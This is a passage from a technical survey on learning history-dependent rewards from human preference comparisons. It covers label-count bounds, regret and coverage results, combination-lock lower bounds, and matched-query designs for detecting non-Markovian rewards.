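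| Kind of reward | Numbers to learn | Bits for the update rule | Labels that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary Markov | 40 | 0 | 180,000 |
| Two memory states | 80 | 80 | 400,000 |
| Three memory states | 120 | 190 | 640,000 |
| Stage-dependent Markov | 400 | 0 | 1.8 million |
| Ten memory states | 400 | 1,329 | 2.5 million |
| Arbitrary utility | 10^16 | 0 | 5 × 10^19 |

These are upper bounds, and a learner may need far fewer labels. They also assume that the labeler's reward is one of the candidates and that the link function is correct. But they show that history dependence does not in itself require many more labels. A reward with three memory states needs about a third as many labels as a stage-dependent Markov reward, because it uses the same rewards at every step. The memory structure accounts for only a sixth of the three-state reward's labels. Even a reward with ten memory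 states, enough to count the steps, needs less than 50% more labels than the stage-dependent reward.

The bound does not cover computing time. There are about 2 × 10^57 update tables with three memory states, and finding the smallest automaton that fits given data is computationally hard in general.

REMAP, the algorithm from *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, chooses its own queries, so it doesn't have to try every table, but it needs noiseless answers. If the set of possible steps and outputs is fixed, learning an automaton with *k* states from counterexamples of length up to *m* takes on the order of mk² ln(mk²) comparisons. With three states, two possible outputs, 40 possible steps and *m* = 10, REMAP sorts at most 5,289 sequences and proposes an automaton to the teacher at most four times. The teacher must give the correct value of each counterexample. In REMAP,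 a sequence's value is the output of its final state, so these counts don't apply directly to a machine that adds up rewards along the way.

### Predicting labels and recovering the reward

A model can predict labels well and still have the wrong reward, for two reasons.

First, the bound limits the average error over the queries the learner asked. In the key-and-door example, suppose only one query in a million shows someone trying the door with the key. A set of 640,000 labels will more likely than not contain no such query, and in that case a model without memory can fit the data as well as the correct one. An agent trained on that model's reward would have no reason to fetch the key.

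The other is that choice probabilities hardly change when the utility gap is large. If the true gap is 5, any estimate above about 2.8, including 50, predicts the choice probability to within 0.05. This ambiguity can remain even if the same query appears thousands of times. For small errors, the error in utility is roughly the error in probability divided by p(1 − p), where p is the choice probability, and p(1 − p) is close to zero when the choice is nearly certain.

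The 390 queries for a stage-dependent reward avoid the first problem because they include every state-action pair at every step. Such a set is harder to plan for a reward with memory, because it is unknown which histories lead to which memory state. With three memory states, the update table has 120 entries, and a query can test at most 20 of them, ten for each trajectory. If no trajectory in the data reaches some combination of memory state, environment state and action, the labels don't determine the reward or the next memory state for that combination.

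## How many comparisons does it take to learn a good policy?

A learner that only needs a good policy can leave much of the reward unknown, because it doesn't have to measure how much worse each alternative is. For example, measuring a utility gap of 3 precisely takes about 2,200 labels, but ten are usually enough to show which trajectory is better. The learner can also ignore states that good policies never visit, and it can stop once the remaining candidates differ by less than an acceptable loss ε.

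If the reward can be any function of the history, finding the best of a million trajectories can take about as long as checking them all.

### Regret, eluder dimension and coverage

Cumulative regret is the total value lost while learning. In each of *T* rounds, the learner runs two policies, π and π′, and a labeler compares the resulting trajectories. If V(π) is a policy's expected utility and π* is the best policy, then

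Regret(T) = Σₜ [ V(π*) − ½V(πₜ) − ½V(πₜ′) ].

The regret of a learner that never improves grows in proportion to *T*, the number of rounds. Most guarantees bound regret by c√T, so the average loss per round is at most c/√T. After c²/ε² rounds, a policy picked at random from those the learner has used has an expected loss of at most ε, so a bound on regret also limits the number of comparisons needed.

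The eluder dimension measures how often a learner's past data can fail to predict the next case. A trajectory in a list is new if two candidate utilities nearly agree on all the earlier trajectories but clearly disagree on this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest list in which every trajectory is new. If the utility is a weighted sum of *d* known features, the dimension is about *d*, because *d* trajectories with independent features determine all the weights. If the utility is arbitrary, the dimension is the total number of trajectories. In a bound, the eluder dimension limits how many times the learner can be badly wrong.

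Coverage matters when the data are fixed in advance. It compares how often the target policy does something with how often the data contain it:

C_traj = max over τ of P_π(τ) / P_data(τ)
C_sa = max over h, s, a of P_π(s, a at step h) / P_data(s, a at step h).

Either factor is 1 if the data come from the target policy, and infinite if the policy does something that never appears in the data. The factor multiplies the number of comparisons needed, because a reward that is accurate on average over the data may still be wrong on the few trajectories the policy produces most often.

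### Online learning with a restricted reward

For a utility that is a weighted sum of *d* known trajectory features, the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues has regret of the order SHd√T if the transition probabilities are known, and

(√d + H² + S)√(dT) + √(SATH)

if they are not, apart from logarithmic factors. Neither expression is exponential in *H*, although the best policy may depend on the history and the number of history-dependent policies is more than exponential. Only policies that are optimal for some choice of the *d* weights matter, and Pacchiano and colleagues prove that the logarithm of the effective number of these is polynomial. Giving every trajectory a feature of its own would cover any utility, but *d* would then equal the number of trajectories.

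*Human-in-the-Loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) replaces linear features with general function classes, and the number of comparisons needed depends on their eluder dimensions. It also allows preferences that don't come from a utility. The goal in that case is a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy whose trajectories win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy.

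Both methods need new labels in every round, so training has to wait for people. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect all the trajectories before asking for any labels. Their algorithm first learns the transitions. It then repeatedly picks the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. Labelers compare the resulting trajectories, and the learner fits a reward and plans with it. The number of labels is of the order

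κ²d²/ε²,

where κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) for any choice probability *p* that the permitted utilities allow. This is the inverse of the information in the least informative label. Learning the transitions takes further trajectories but no further labels. The formula contains neither *S* nor *A*, but in a problem without special features, *d* equals *SA*, so the number of labels grows as (SA)². It also leaves out a factor of H⁵. The theorem assumes an additive reward, with *d* known features at each step, so it doesn't cover history dependence.

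In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin place an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the labeler. When the algorithm requests a reward for a trajectory, the interface checks whether all the reward functions that fit the labeler's answers so far roughly agree on how much better the trajectory is than a fixed reference trajectory. If they do, the interface returns that value without querying the labeler. Otherwise, the labeler compares the two trajectories many times, and the interface converts how often each one is preferred into a utility difference and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

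For linear rewards, the eluder dimension limits the number of trajectories that need labels to about *d*. Each needs a number of labels proportional to *d*, so the total grows as d² for a fixed tolerance. For rewards defined on whole trajectories, the algorithm that Wang and colleagues use requires a tolerance of the order ε/√d, which raises the total to κ²d³/ε². The algorithm runs for the same number of episodes as it would with a directly observed reward, so learning from preferences adds only the labels.

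### Internal states

For their learning guarantees, Kausik and colleagues assume that the observed history determines the labeler's internal state, such as a reader's confidence that a text is going somewhere, through an unknown function g, called a decoder. The reward at step *h* is then

f(history) = r(s, g(earlier history), a),

where *s* and *a* are the current state and action. The learner knows which decoders and rewards are possible, but not which are correct.

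Even when the reward depends on the history, the environment itself is still Markov. Two histories that end in the same state and action lead to the same distribution over next states, so the learner can pool their data. This avoids most of the work a standard algorithm would do if it treated each history as a separate state. That algorithm would estimate what happens next after each history separately, so the amount of data it needs would be (SA)^Ω(H), meaning that the exponent grows at least in proportion to *H*. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 40^9 histories, about 3 × 10^14, before the last step.

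Kausik and colleagues' algorithm, POR-UCRL, therefore learns the transitions from single steps and the reward from histories. It keeps a set of plausible transition models and a set of plausible rewards, and runs the policy with the highest value under any combination of the two. Either this policy performs well or the new data reduce one of the sets. If labelers give feedback at *p* of the steps, the regret is of the order

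( pS√(HA) + Σ √(d_E d_C) ) √T,

where the sum is over those *p* steps. For each one, d_E is the eluder dimension of the possible reward functions, and d_C is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate them all.

The first term is the number of samples needed to learn the transitions, and it is now polynomial. The second is the number needed to learn the reward, which the method doesn't remove. For *d* linear features, d_E and d_C are both about *d*. For an arbitrary utility, both are about (SA)^H, so the second term is again exponential in H. Separating transition learning from reward learning therefore helps only if d_E and d_C are both small for the reward class.

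The policy also has to use the history. Kausik and colleagues prove that an algorithm restricted to memoryless policies can have regret proportional to *T*, even if those policies can depend on the time step.

This guarantee applies when a labeler scores each trajectory separately. It cannot be extended to comparisons by treating the two episodes as one larger episode whose score is the difference in utility, because the learner maximises that score by running one excellent policy and one terrible one. Half of its episodes are then terrible, so the regret grows in proportion to *T*.

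Kausik and colleagues' reduction works as follows:

1. Keep the set of models that fit the comparisons so far.
2. Discard every policy that is not optimal under any of these models.
3. From the remaining policies, run the pair whose difference in value is most uncertain.
4. Add the labeler's answer to the data and repeat.

With high probability, the best policy is never discarded, so it is one of the candidates in step 3. The difference between it and either policy the learner runs is therefore no more uncertain than the difference the learner is testing. As this uncertainty shrinks, so does the possible loss. Regret is of the same order as with scores, because using reward differences raises the eluder dimension by a factor of at most 9, at half the tolerance. The procedure shows how many comparisons are enough, but searching over all history-dependent policies is usually impractical.

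### The combination lock

Kausik and colleagues use a combination lock to show when history dependence unavoidably requires many comparisons. The lock has *H* digits with *A* options each. The environment has only one state, and each action sets the next digit. At each digit, the lock can click only if all the digits so far are correct.

Suppose the lock has ten digits with four options each, and it always clicks when a digit is correct. Someone who hears the clicks can find the digits one at a time, with at most four attempts per digit and 40 in total. If each click is audible only with probability *q*, the search takes about 1/*q* times as long.

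Without the clicks, the only feedback is whether the lock opens at the end. There are 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations, and every wrong one gives the same result, even if nine of its ten digits are correct. Kausik and colleagues prove that the regret of any algorithm is then at least of the order √(A^H T). Their proof is for scores, but comparisons don't help. A labeler comparing two wrong combinations picks either with equal probability, so until the correct combination appears in a query, the answers can only rule out combinations already tried. Each query tests two, so the correct one takes at least 262,000 queries to appear on average, or 12 days of continuous labeling at four seconds per query. Even then, a Bradley–Terry labeler who values an open lock at 1 and a closed one at 0 would choose the correct combination only 73% of the time, so the learner would need further comparisons to recognise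 it.

The reward in this example is simple. It needs only one bit of memory, recording whether all digits so far are correct, if the update rule can depend on the step. Identifying one lock among 4^10 takes only 20 bits, and by the bound for finite lists of candidates, about 13,500 labels are enough to predict choices with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 at 95% confidence. But a model that predicts 50% for every query has a far smaller error than that on random combinations, so predictions this accurate do not help open the lock. In the regret bound, d_C is only about 14, while d_E is at least 4^10 − 2.

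Feedback at every digit makes the problem easy for a person, but POR-UCRL's guarantee doesn't reflect this because it treats the reward at each step as a separate function to learn. Kausik and colleagues therefore also analyse GOLF, an existing algorithm that learns the expected future reward of each action after each history and requires estimates at successive steps to be consistent. They measure how hard it is to correct the estimates at one step once those at earlier steps are accurate. For the lock with clicks, this measure equals *A*, which is 4 here, while the standard measure is again at least 4^10 − 2. In practice, the analysis suggests using the same network for all time steps instead of training one for each.

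### Fixed data

Often the comparisons already exist and the learner can't choose new ones. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow any class of trajectory utilities, including history-dependent ones. Their algorithm finds the utility that best fits the data and keeps all others that fit almost as well. It then picks the policy whose advantage over a reference, such as the average trajectory in the data, is largest under the least favourable of these utilities. The reference is necessary because comparisons determine only differences. For *N* candidate utilities, the number of comparisons is at most of the order

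κ² C_traj log N / ε².

The data need to cover only the target policy, and the factor C_traj can be smaller if the candidate utilities are similar enough. Zhan and colleagues also prove that some dependence on C_traj is unavoidable in general.

In an example with one state, four actions and ten steps, every action is equally likely at each step in the data, and the target policy always produces the same trajectory. The target policy's action at each step appears in a quarter of the data, so C_sa is 4. Its whole trajectory appears on average once in every 4^10 trajectories, so C_traj is 1,048,576.

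If the reward is Markov, the smaller factor is the relevant one. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved this with what they call the change of trajectory measure lemma. Let *f* be the difference between the true reward and the fitted one, and let f(τ) be its sum along a trajectory. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the lemma is

E_π[ f(τ)² ] ≤ H³ C_sa E_data[ f(τ)² ].

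An accurate total on the data therefore implies an accurate total under the new policy. To show this, the proof must rule out large errors at different steps that cancel in the data but add up under the new policy. Consider a state that appears often in the data. Given that state, what happened before is independent of what happens afterwards. If the error before it varied a lot, nothing afterwards could reliably cancel it, and the total error would vary too. Since the total error is small, the error up to that state must be nearly constant, and so must the error after it. States where this fails are rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most C_sa times as often, so it holds at every step along most of the new policy's trajectories.

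The argument works only if the reward is additive. If *f* depends on the history, the error after a state can depend on how the agent got there, so it can cancel the earlier error every time. *f* can also be zero on every trajectory except the one the target policy produces. In the ten-step example, the mean squared error under the policy is then 1,048,576 times that in the data, while H³C_sa is only 4,000.

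Partial history dependence lies in between. With uniform data, the largest possible ratio of the two errors equals the number of independent parameters in the utility, including the constant:

| What the reward at each step may depend on | Largest ratio of squared errors |
|---|---|
| Current action | 31 |
| Current action and the one before | 112 |
| Last three actions | 400 |
| All actions so far | 1,048,576 |

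A short memory of recent actions therefore costs little here, though each further action makes the ratio about four times larger.

The problem remains if the state includes the history. The lemma then applies, but the last state identifies the whole trajectory, so C_sa equals C_traj. Jia and colleagues note that this is the case for language models, where the state is the text so far. Adding even a small memory to the state can have the same effect. In the lock, the first nine digits are all correct in one of every 4^9 trajectories under uniform data, and the last digit is then correct a quarter of the time. The coverage factor for that combination of memory and action is therefore 4^10 again, even though the memory has only two values.

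Zhan and colleagues' 2023 paper also has a theorem that seems to contradict the lemma, because it shows that C_sa is not enough even when the reward is additive. The counterexample is close to the two-step example with actions *a* and *b*. Suppose the data contain only *ab* and *ba*, in equal numbers. Each action occurs half the time at each step, so C_sa is 2. One possible reward gives 1 for every *a*, and another gives 1 for every *b*. Both make *ab* and *ba* worth 1, so under either reward the labels are equally likely to favor each trajectory. The best trajectory is *aa* under the first reward and *bb* under the second, and no amount of this data can determine which to choose.

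The two results are compatible because the lemma assumes that a single Markovian policy generated the data. With only one state, such a policy chooses each action independently of the previous one, so if it produces both *ab* and *ba*, it also produces *aa* and *bb*. Pooling data from a policy that always plays *ab* and another that always plays *ba* breaks this assumption. Real datasets often combine several policies, so good coverage of states and actions isn't enough reason to trust a fitted Markov reward.

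### Rates and the range of utilities

The table lists how many comparisons are enough for a loss of ε, leaving out logarithmic factors in the accuracy or confidence. Some rows also leave out powers of *H*. *R* is the range of the utilities, and *N* is the number of candidates.

| Work | Data | Assumption about the reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Online | *d* known trajectory features | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² |
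| Chen and colleagues (2022) | Online | General preference class | Depends on eluder dimensions |
| Zhan and colleagues (2024) | Collected before labeling | Additive, *d* known features per step | κ²d²/ε² |
| Wang and colleagues | Online | General class; rate for *d* trajectory features | κ²d³/ε² |
| Kausik and colleagues | Online | Internal states, feedback at the end | (HS²A + d_E d_C)/ε² |
| Zhan and colleagues (2023) | Fixed | Any class of trajectory utilities | κ²C_traj log N/ε² |
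| Jia and colleagues | Fixed, from one Markovian policy | Markov | H³R²e^(4R) C_sa log N/ε² |

For the Bradley–Terry model, κ is 2 + e^R + e^(−R). It is about 5 for a range R of 1, 150 for a range of 5 and 22,000 for a range of 10. At a range of 10, κ² is almost 500 million. Kausik and colleagues treat the slope of the link function as a constant, so κ does not appear in their rate, but the rate has the same dependence on the range. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the range grows with the episode length *H*, and all these bounds become exponential in *H* even for Markov rewards.

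This exponential dependence, which Jia and colleagues call a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley–Terry model, holds for data in which good trajectories are compared only with much worse ones. Suppose two trajectories are worth 10 and 10.5 and a third is worth 0. Estimating the difference between the best two with a standard error of 0.25 takes almost two million labels if the labeler compares each of them only with the third, but about 70 if the labeler compares them directly.

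A learner that chooses its own queries can take advantage of this by comparing new behaviour with the best it has found so far. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) Scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), Mingyu Chen and colleagues used this idea for language models that answer single prompts. They proved that their algorithm, SE-POPO, needs a number of comparisons that grows only polynomially with the range. The learner no longer needs so many extra comparisons to make up for uninformative labels, but it still has to search for good behaviour. In the lock, that search takes hundreds of thousands of queries even though the range is only 1.

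Both papers by Zhan and colleagues reduce the range in another way, by asking labelers to compare two actions in the same state. The papers assume that people judge an action by how much the agent can earn afterward by acting optimally. The exponential factor then depends on the most that a single action can lose, which is often much less than the range of rewards over whole trajectories. In the lock, one wrong digit loses the whole reward, so the range stays the same. These comparisons would reveal the combination one digit at a time, but only if the labeler already knew it.

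## Which queries reveal long-range dependence?

Comparisons of segments of *L* steps can't show that one step changes the value of another step *L* or more steps later, unless the labeler learns in some other way what happened before the segment.

### Segment length and visible lag

In the key-and-door example, picking up the key and turning the handle are two steps apart, so a three-step segment is just long enough. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared segments of at most three actions, which is enough for that example but not for a longer walk to the door. The clips in Christiano and colleagues' work lasted one to two seconds, so nothing that happened before a clip could affect the answer. Early and colleagues adapted a simulated moon landing so that the lander must take off again after 50 steps on the pad. A labeler who sees 50 steps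 or fewer can't tell whether take-off is due. Early and colleagues used a formula to label whole episodes of up to 500 steps, so their results don't show whether people could follow episodes that long.

Longer segments leave time for fewer queries. If a labeler watches *N* steps of footage cut into segments of length *L*, the footage contains N(1 − d/L) pairs of steps that are *d* apart. For 1,000 steps of footage and a dependence that spans 20 steps, the numbers are:

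| Segment length | Queries | Visible pairs of steps 20 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 0 |
| 25 | 20 | 200 |
| 50 | 10 | 600 |
| 100 | 5 | 800 |

Each query still yields a single choice, however long the segments are. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, analyse this trade-off for a labeler who adds up the discounted rewards in a segment and then guesses how well the agent will do after the clip ends. If the guess is wrong by at most ν, the error in a policy's estimated value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

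(1/(1 − γ)) √( L log(2/δ) / N ) + γ^(L−1) ν.

The first term grows with *L* because the same footage gives fewer segments. The second term shrinks with *L* because the guess applies to a later, more heavily discounted future. In a simulated running task with computer-generated labels, Assmus and colleagues tried segment lengths from 5 to 40 steps, and the best length rose with the amount of footage available.

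*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound in which doubling the segment length cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of between two and four, ignoring logarithmic terms. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested lengths from 1 to 20 with synthetic labels and found that the benefit of longer segments ranged from large to none, depending on the experiment. All three works assume a Markov reward, so they don't address the main reason for using long segments here, which is that short ones don't reveal long-range dependence at all.

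Measurements on people are harder to find, and they concern how hard the comparisons are more than how long the segments are. *S-EPOA* (2024) showed people pairs of clips with an instruction such as to run as fast as possible, and their choices matched the true returns less often when the two clips had closer returns. In *FARPLS* (2024), people who saw extra information about each robot trajectory took significantly longer to label than people who did not. A caption such as "the agent already has the key" could make a short segment sufficient, but reading it takes time, and the designer has to know in advance that the key matters.

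### Two beginnings and two endings

The most direct test uses two beginnings, *h* and *h′*, that have the same length and end in the same state, and two endings, *w* and *v*. The labeler compares *hw* with *hv*, and separately *h′w* with *h′v*. Under a Markov reward, the shared beginning's reward cancels in each comparison, so the labeler should prefer *w* to *v* equally often in both queries. If the preference changes with the beginning, the reward depends on history.

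In the two-step example, the beginnings are the first actions *a* and *b*, and the endings are the second actions. The labeler who likes change picks *ab* over *aa* 73% of the time and *ba* over *bb* 73% of the time. The log-odds in favour of ending with *b* are therefore 1 after *a* and −1 after *b*, and their difference is the interaction contrast of 2.

This test doesn't require knowing the link function, because equal differences in utility give equal choice probabilities under any link, provided that the labeler's noise doesn't depend on the beginning of the trajectory. A change in the choice probability from 73% to 60% rules out a Markov reward even though the preference doesn't reverse, given enough labels to exclude chance. But if the labeler never makes mistakes, only a reversal or a tie is visible.

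Comparing trajectories that share a single beginning isn't enough to reveal long-range dependence. The preference for *ab* over *aa* fits a Markov reward in which *b* is worth 1 more than *a* at the second step. Trying every possible second action after *a* would not help, because a Markov reward can give each one a value that fits the answers. Repeating the comparisons after a different first action tests whether the same values still fit.

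The same four trajectories can also form queries with matched endings, *hw* against *h′w* and *hv* against *h′v*. These queries measure the same contrast but can require many more labels if one beginning is much better than the other. Suppose that fetching the key is worth 5 in itself and opening the door is worth another 1. With matched endings, the labeler prefers the trajectory with the key 99.8% of the time if both trajectories end with trying the door and 99.3% if both end with waiting. With shared beginnings, the labeler prefers trying the door to waiting 73% of the time with the key and 50% without it. Measuring the contrast to the same accuracy takes about 60 times as many labels with matched endings, because each label provides little information when the labeler almost always prefers the same trajectory.

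### Why random pairs rarely match

In a problem with one state, four actions and ten steps, a dataset of 10,000 pairs of trajectories, each chosen uniformly at random, has less than a one in a thousand chance of containing even one matched set with shared beginnings. For a given cut, two given pairs form such a set with probability 2/4^20, and there are nine places to cut and about 50 million ways to choose two pairs.

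Random pairs are still useful when the form of the dependence is known. If the only dependence is a bonus for changing action, nearly every trajectory earns that bonus several times, and a model with a parameter for it can learn its size from unmatched pairs. The matched design matters more when the learner has not been told which past events affect the reward, or when the relevant combination of events is rare. For example, random footage of the building might show few people who fetch the key and then try the door.

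### Dependence on several earlier steps

Queries to the labeler who prefers an odd number of *b*s need a more careful design. After *aa*, this labeler prefers to end with *b*, and after *ba*, with *a*. If the middle action is *b* instead, both preferences reverse. If we chose the middle action at random and pooled the answers, both endings would be equally popular after either first action, and we might conclude that the first action doesn't matter. So the other beginning steps must stay fixed within a matched set.

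To show that three steps interact jointly, the learner needs the contrast between the first and last steps for each middle action. The contrast is 2 when the middle action is *a* and −2 when it is *b*, and computing the difference of 4 takes eight trajectories. For the labeler who counts changes of action, both contrasts are zero, because the first and third actions each affect the count only by whether they match the second.

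In general, a joint dependence on *k* steps takes 2^k trajectories, one for each combination of two options at each step. A systematic check can start from a reference trajectory and change *k* of its steps. With ten steps and four actions, each changed step has three alternatives, which gives these counts:

| Steps that interact | Trajectories in one matched set | Queries with shared beginnings | Matched sets | Different trajectories in all the sets |
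|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 405 | 436 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3,240 | 3,676 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 17,010 | 20,686 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 59,049 | 1,048,576 |

Noise increases the number of labels needed. Even if every choice is close to 50–50, measuring one contrast with a standard error of 0.5 takes 64 labels for two steps, 256 for three and 1,024 for four.

The choice of reference trajectory also affects which dependences a query can reveal. For the combination lock without clicks, if all ten digits of the reference are wrong, every contrast is zero until the learner changes all ten at once. If the reference is the correct combination, four trajectories are enough to show that two digits interact. A small matched set can therefore reveal a long dependence, but only if the rest of the trajectory lets that dependence affect the reward.

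### Finding the missing experiment

Data that cover every memory state can still miss a dependence. In Murjani and Patel's T-maze example, an agent that sees a cue and then always waits never finds out whether running down the corridor would show the cue again. They prove that if someone starts with 3 to 1 odds in favor of the model that remembers the cue, the odds remain 3 to 1 after any number of episodes of waiting. In their practical example, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after each late delivery, so the planner's records can never show whether delays persist into the next period. A single shipment sent on that route right after a late one would test this.

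The PEC algorithm takes two candidate models and the policy that collected the data. It runs both models on the same history and tracks the pair of memory states they are in. These pairs are the states of a product automaton. Starting from the two initial states, PEC follows every action the policy can take and every observation that can result. At each pair, it checks whether the two models give different probabilities for the next observation after any of those actions. If the probabilities match at every reachable pair, the policy's data cannot separate the models at any sample size.

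A second search that allows other actions can then find the missing experiment. In the T-maze, it reaches the pair in which the first model has stored "left" and the second has stored nothing, and it returns the action "run". The first model predicts that running will show left again, while the second gives left and right equal chances. Since PEC visits pairs in order of distance from the start, it returns the shortest such experiment.

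The number of memory pairs limits the search, so PEC doesn't have to list every history. It agreed with a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models that Murjani and Patel tested, and it took 4.65 seconds to certify a case with about a million memory pairs. But PEC only compares two models that are already specified, so it can't certify that the data exclude every other possible memory.

### The same search for comparisons

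Murjani and Patel work with observations rather than preferences. The same idea leads to a search for pairs of trajectories, but this adaptation is an inference from their method, and they do not prove it.

Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities that two candidate reward machines give to whole trajectories, and let

D(τ) = u₁(τ) − u₂(τ).

If the link function is strictly increasing, the machines predict different answers to a query exactly when D differs between its two trajectories. The program therefore searches for the possible trajectories with the largest and smallest D. It can run both machines side by side and record the largest and smallest running totals of the difference in reward for each combination of time step, environment state and the two machines' memory states. If the largest and smallest totals at the end of the episode are equal, no query separates the machines; otherwise, the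 trajectories that produce those totals form a query that does.

In a deterministic environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, computing each extreme for two machines with three memory states apiece takes at most 3,600 updates. By comparison, there are about 5 × 10^11 pairs of trajectories from a fixed start.

The search finds no difference in two-step episodes between the labeler who counts changes and the one who prefers an odd number of *b*s. In three-step episodes, D is largest for *bab*, at 2, and smallest for *bbb*, at −1. The labeler who counts changes would pick *bab* over *bbb* 88% of the time, and the other would pick it 27% of the time. These predictions are further apart than the 50% and 73% for *bbb* against *aaa*. The pair with the largest difference in utility isn't always the best one to ask about, because gaps of 5 and 10 produce almost the same answers.

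Ruling out every Markov reward requires a matched set, which the search can find if the learner has a particular memory in mind. The program runs two copies of the same machine from the same environment state but different memory states, and applies the same ending to both. It looks for the endings that give the largest and smallest difference in reward between the copies. For example, if two people are in the hall with two steps left and only one has the key, going to the door and turning the handle gives a difference of 1, and waiting twice gives a difference of 0. These are the endings *w* and *v*. Any two histories that lead to the two memory states can serve as the beginnings.

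### Choosing queries while learning

A common rule for choosing queries is to train several reward models and ask about the pairs on which they disagree most, as Christiano and colleagues did. This can fail if all the models are Markov. If the labeler who likes change has not been asked about *bb*, every Markov model that fits the other answers overrates *bb* by the same amount, so the models agree and the rule gives no reason to ask about it. Including some models with memory would create disagreement about *bb*.

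REMAP, from *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, chooses queries to learn a reward with memory. It keeps a table with a row for each beginning and a column for each ending, and it sorts all the resulting sequences by asking the teacher for preferences. It treats two beginnings as reaching the same memory state while their rows match. If adding the same step to both beginnings produces rows that differ, REMAP puts that step in front of the ending that exposed the difference and adds the result as a new column. It therefore builds longer endings only when shorter ones fail to separate two beginnings. Endings of at most *n* − 1 steps are enough to tell apart the states of an automaton with *n* states, however long ago the remembered event happened.

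The table can still miss a distinction that none of its endings exposes. The teacher can check REMAP's automaton for such errors by testing random sequences instead of examining the whole machine. To be 95% sure that the automaton is wrong on at most 1% of sequences, the teacher needs 369 tests in the first round and about 69 more in each later round than in the one before. In 100 runs on each of 14 tasks, with simulated teachers who never contradicted themselves, the share of runs that recovered the correct reward machine approached 100% as the number of tests grew.

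Choosing actions one at a time can miss experiments that are informative only as a sequence. Murjani and Patel tried picking each action by how much it was expected to reveal about which model was correct. No first action was informative by itself in any of their four test environments, so the rule broke ties by the order in which the program listed the actions. It worked reliably in only two environments. In another, the informative experiment was to play one slot machine and then a different one. Neither action was useful alone, but a search over whole sequences found the combination. Similarly, neither query in a matched set can show history dependence without the other, so a selection rule should score them together.

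Carefully designed experiments help mainly when the dependence is long. In the four small environments, where the informative sequences were two to four steps long, uniform random exploration did as well as the designed experiments. Murjani and Patel then built corridors of increasing length with the informative action at the far end. Five designed episodes gave odds of about 1,000 to 1 for the correct model at every length. Five random episodes gave average odds of about 32 to 1 when the sequence had two steps, but only 1.15 to 1 when it had eight.

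### Impossible and unnatural comparisons

A learner can only show trajectories it can produce. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that to answer a query about a sequence of events, an agent must find a trajectory that contains those events. A table that pairs beginnings with endings may include impossible sequences, such as turning a handle while still in the office. Possible trajectories can also be hard to match, and Assmus and colleagues note that some environments don't allow segments with the same starting state. A simulator can usually save a state and resume from it twice, but a physical robot may never repeat its first twenty steps exactly.

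Splicing recordings together isn't a safe substitute. Suppose the recorded state includes only the person's location. The steps "go to the door, turn the handle" then look identical in the data whether or not the person has the key, but the door opens on screen only if they do. If a designer pasted the ending of the recording with the key onto the one without it, the labeler would see a locked door open without a key.

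Matched queries may also tire labelers, who watch nearly the same footage repeatedly. In *FARPLS*, the time per pair fell over a session as people got used to the task. It rose slightly at the end in the group that saw extra information, possibly because the later pairs were harder. Adaptive selection adds waiting time. In *RIME* (2024), labeling for a simulated hopping robot took about 5 minutes of a 20-minute session, because people labeled between rounds of training. If tired labelers answer more randomly, and one half of each matched set always comes late in the session, fatigue can look like history dependence. Randomizing the order prevents this bias.

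Labelers who notice that queries are matched might also try to be consistent. Someone who has just preferred *w* to *v* might repeat that answer after the second beginning, which would hide a real dependence. RIME mixed queries from two algorithms so that people couldn't tell which one they were labeling for, and similar shuffling could separate the halves of a matched set. Labelers may also judge the agent's competence from the beginning of a clip. If the endings stop before the task is finished, a labeler may expect less of an agent that wandered for a minute than of one that went straight to work. The preference between endings could then change with the beginning even if the labeler's reward is Markov. Running both endings to the end of the episode removes the need to guess how the agent will do.

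## Can noisy comparisons show that no Markov reward fits?

Noisy comparisons can rule out every Markov reward, but only from how often labelers give each answer, because a labeler who sometimes errs could give any single answer under any reward. The cancellation criterion and the linear program of Abel and colleagues treat each label as a true preference, so with enough noisy labels they reject every Markov reward, even when the labeler's own reward is Markov.

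Suppose *b* is worth 1 more than *a* at the second step, whatever came first. A Bradley–Terry labeler with this reward picks *ab* over *aa* 73% of the time and *ba* over *bb* 27% of the time. If the labeler answers each query once, the two answers contradict every Markov reward 39% of the time. In half of these contradictions the labeler picks both changing trajectories (*ab* and *ba*), and in the other half both repeating ones (*aa* and *bb*). The labeler who likes change picks both changing trajectories 53% of the time and both repeating ones 7% of the time. Contradictions are therefore common with either labeler, and only the imbalance between the two kinds is evidence against a Markov reward.

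A Markov model's good fit on random pairs is also weak evidence that the true reward is Markov. Suppose episodes have ten steps with four actions each, and each step's reward has a variance of 1 across the actions. The labeler also adds a bonus of 1 for taking *a* at the second step and *b* at the ninth. The best Markov approximation fails to explain only about 0.35% of the variance in utility. Adding the bonus to the model lowers the cross-entropy loss on random pairs by about 0.003 per label, which is easy to overlook. Detecting the bonus takes roughly 1,400 labels on random pairs, even when the two relevant steps are known, but only about 130 in total on two matched queries.

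### The matched-pair test

Under a stage-dependent Markov reward with link function *g*,

P(ab ≻ aa) = g( r(2, b) − r(2, a) )
P(ba ≻ bb) = g( r(2, a) − r(2, b) ).

Because the link is symmetric,

P(ab ≻ aa) + P(ba ≻ bb) = 1.

This holds for every additive utility and every symmetric link. For the labeler who likes change, the sum is 1.46.

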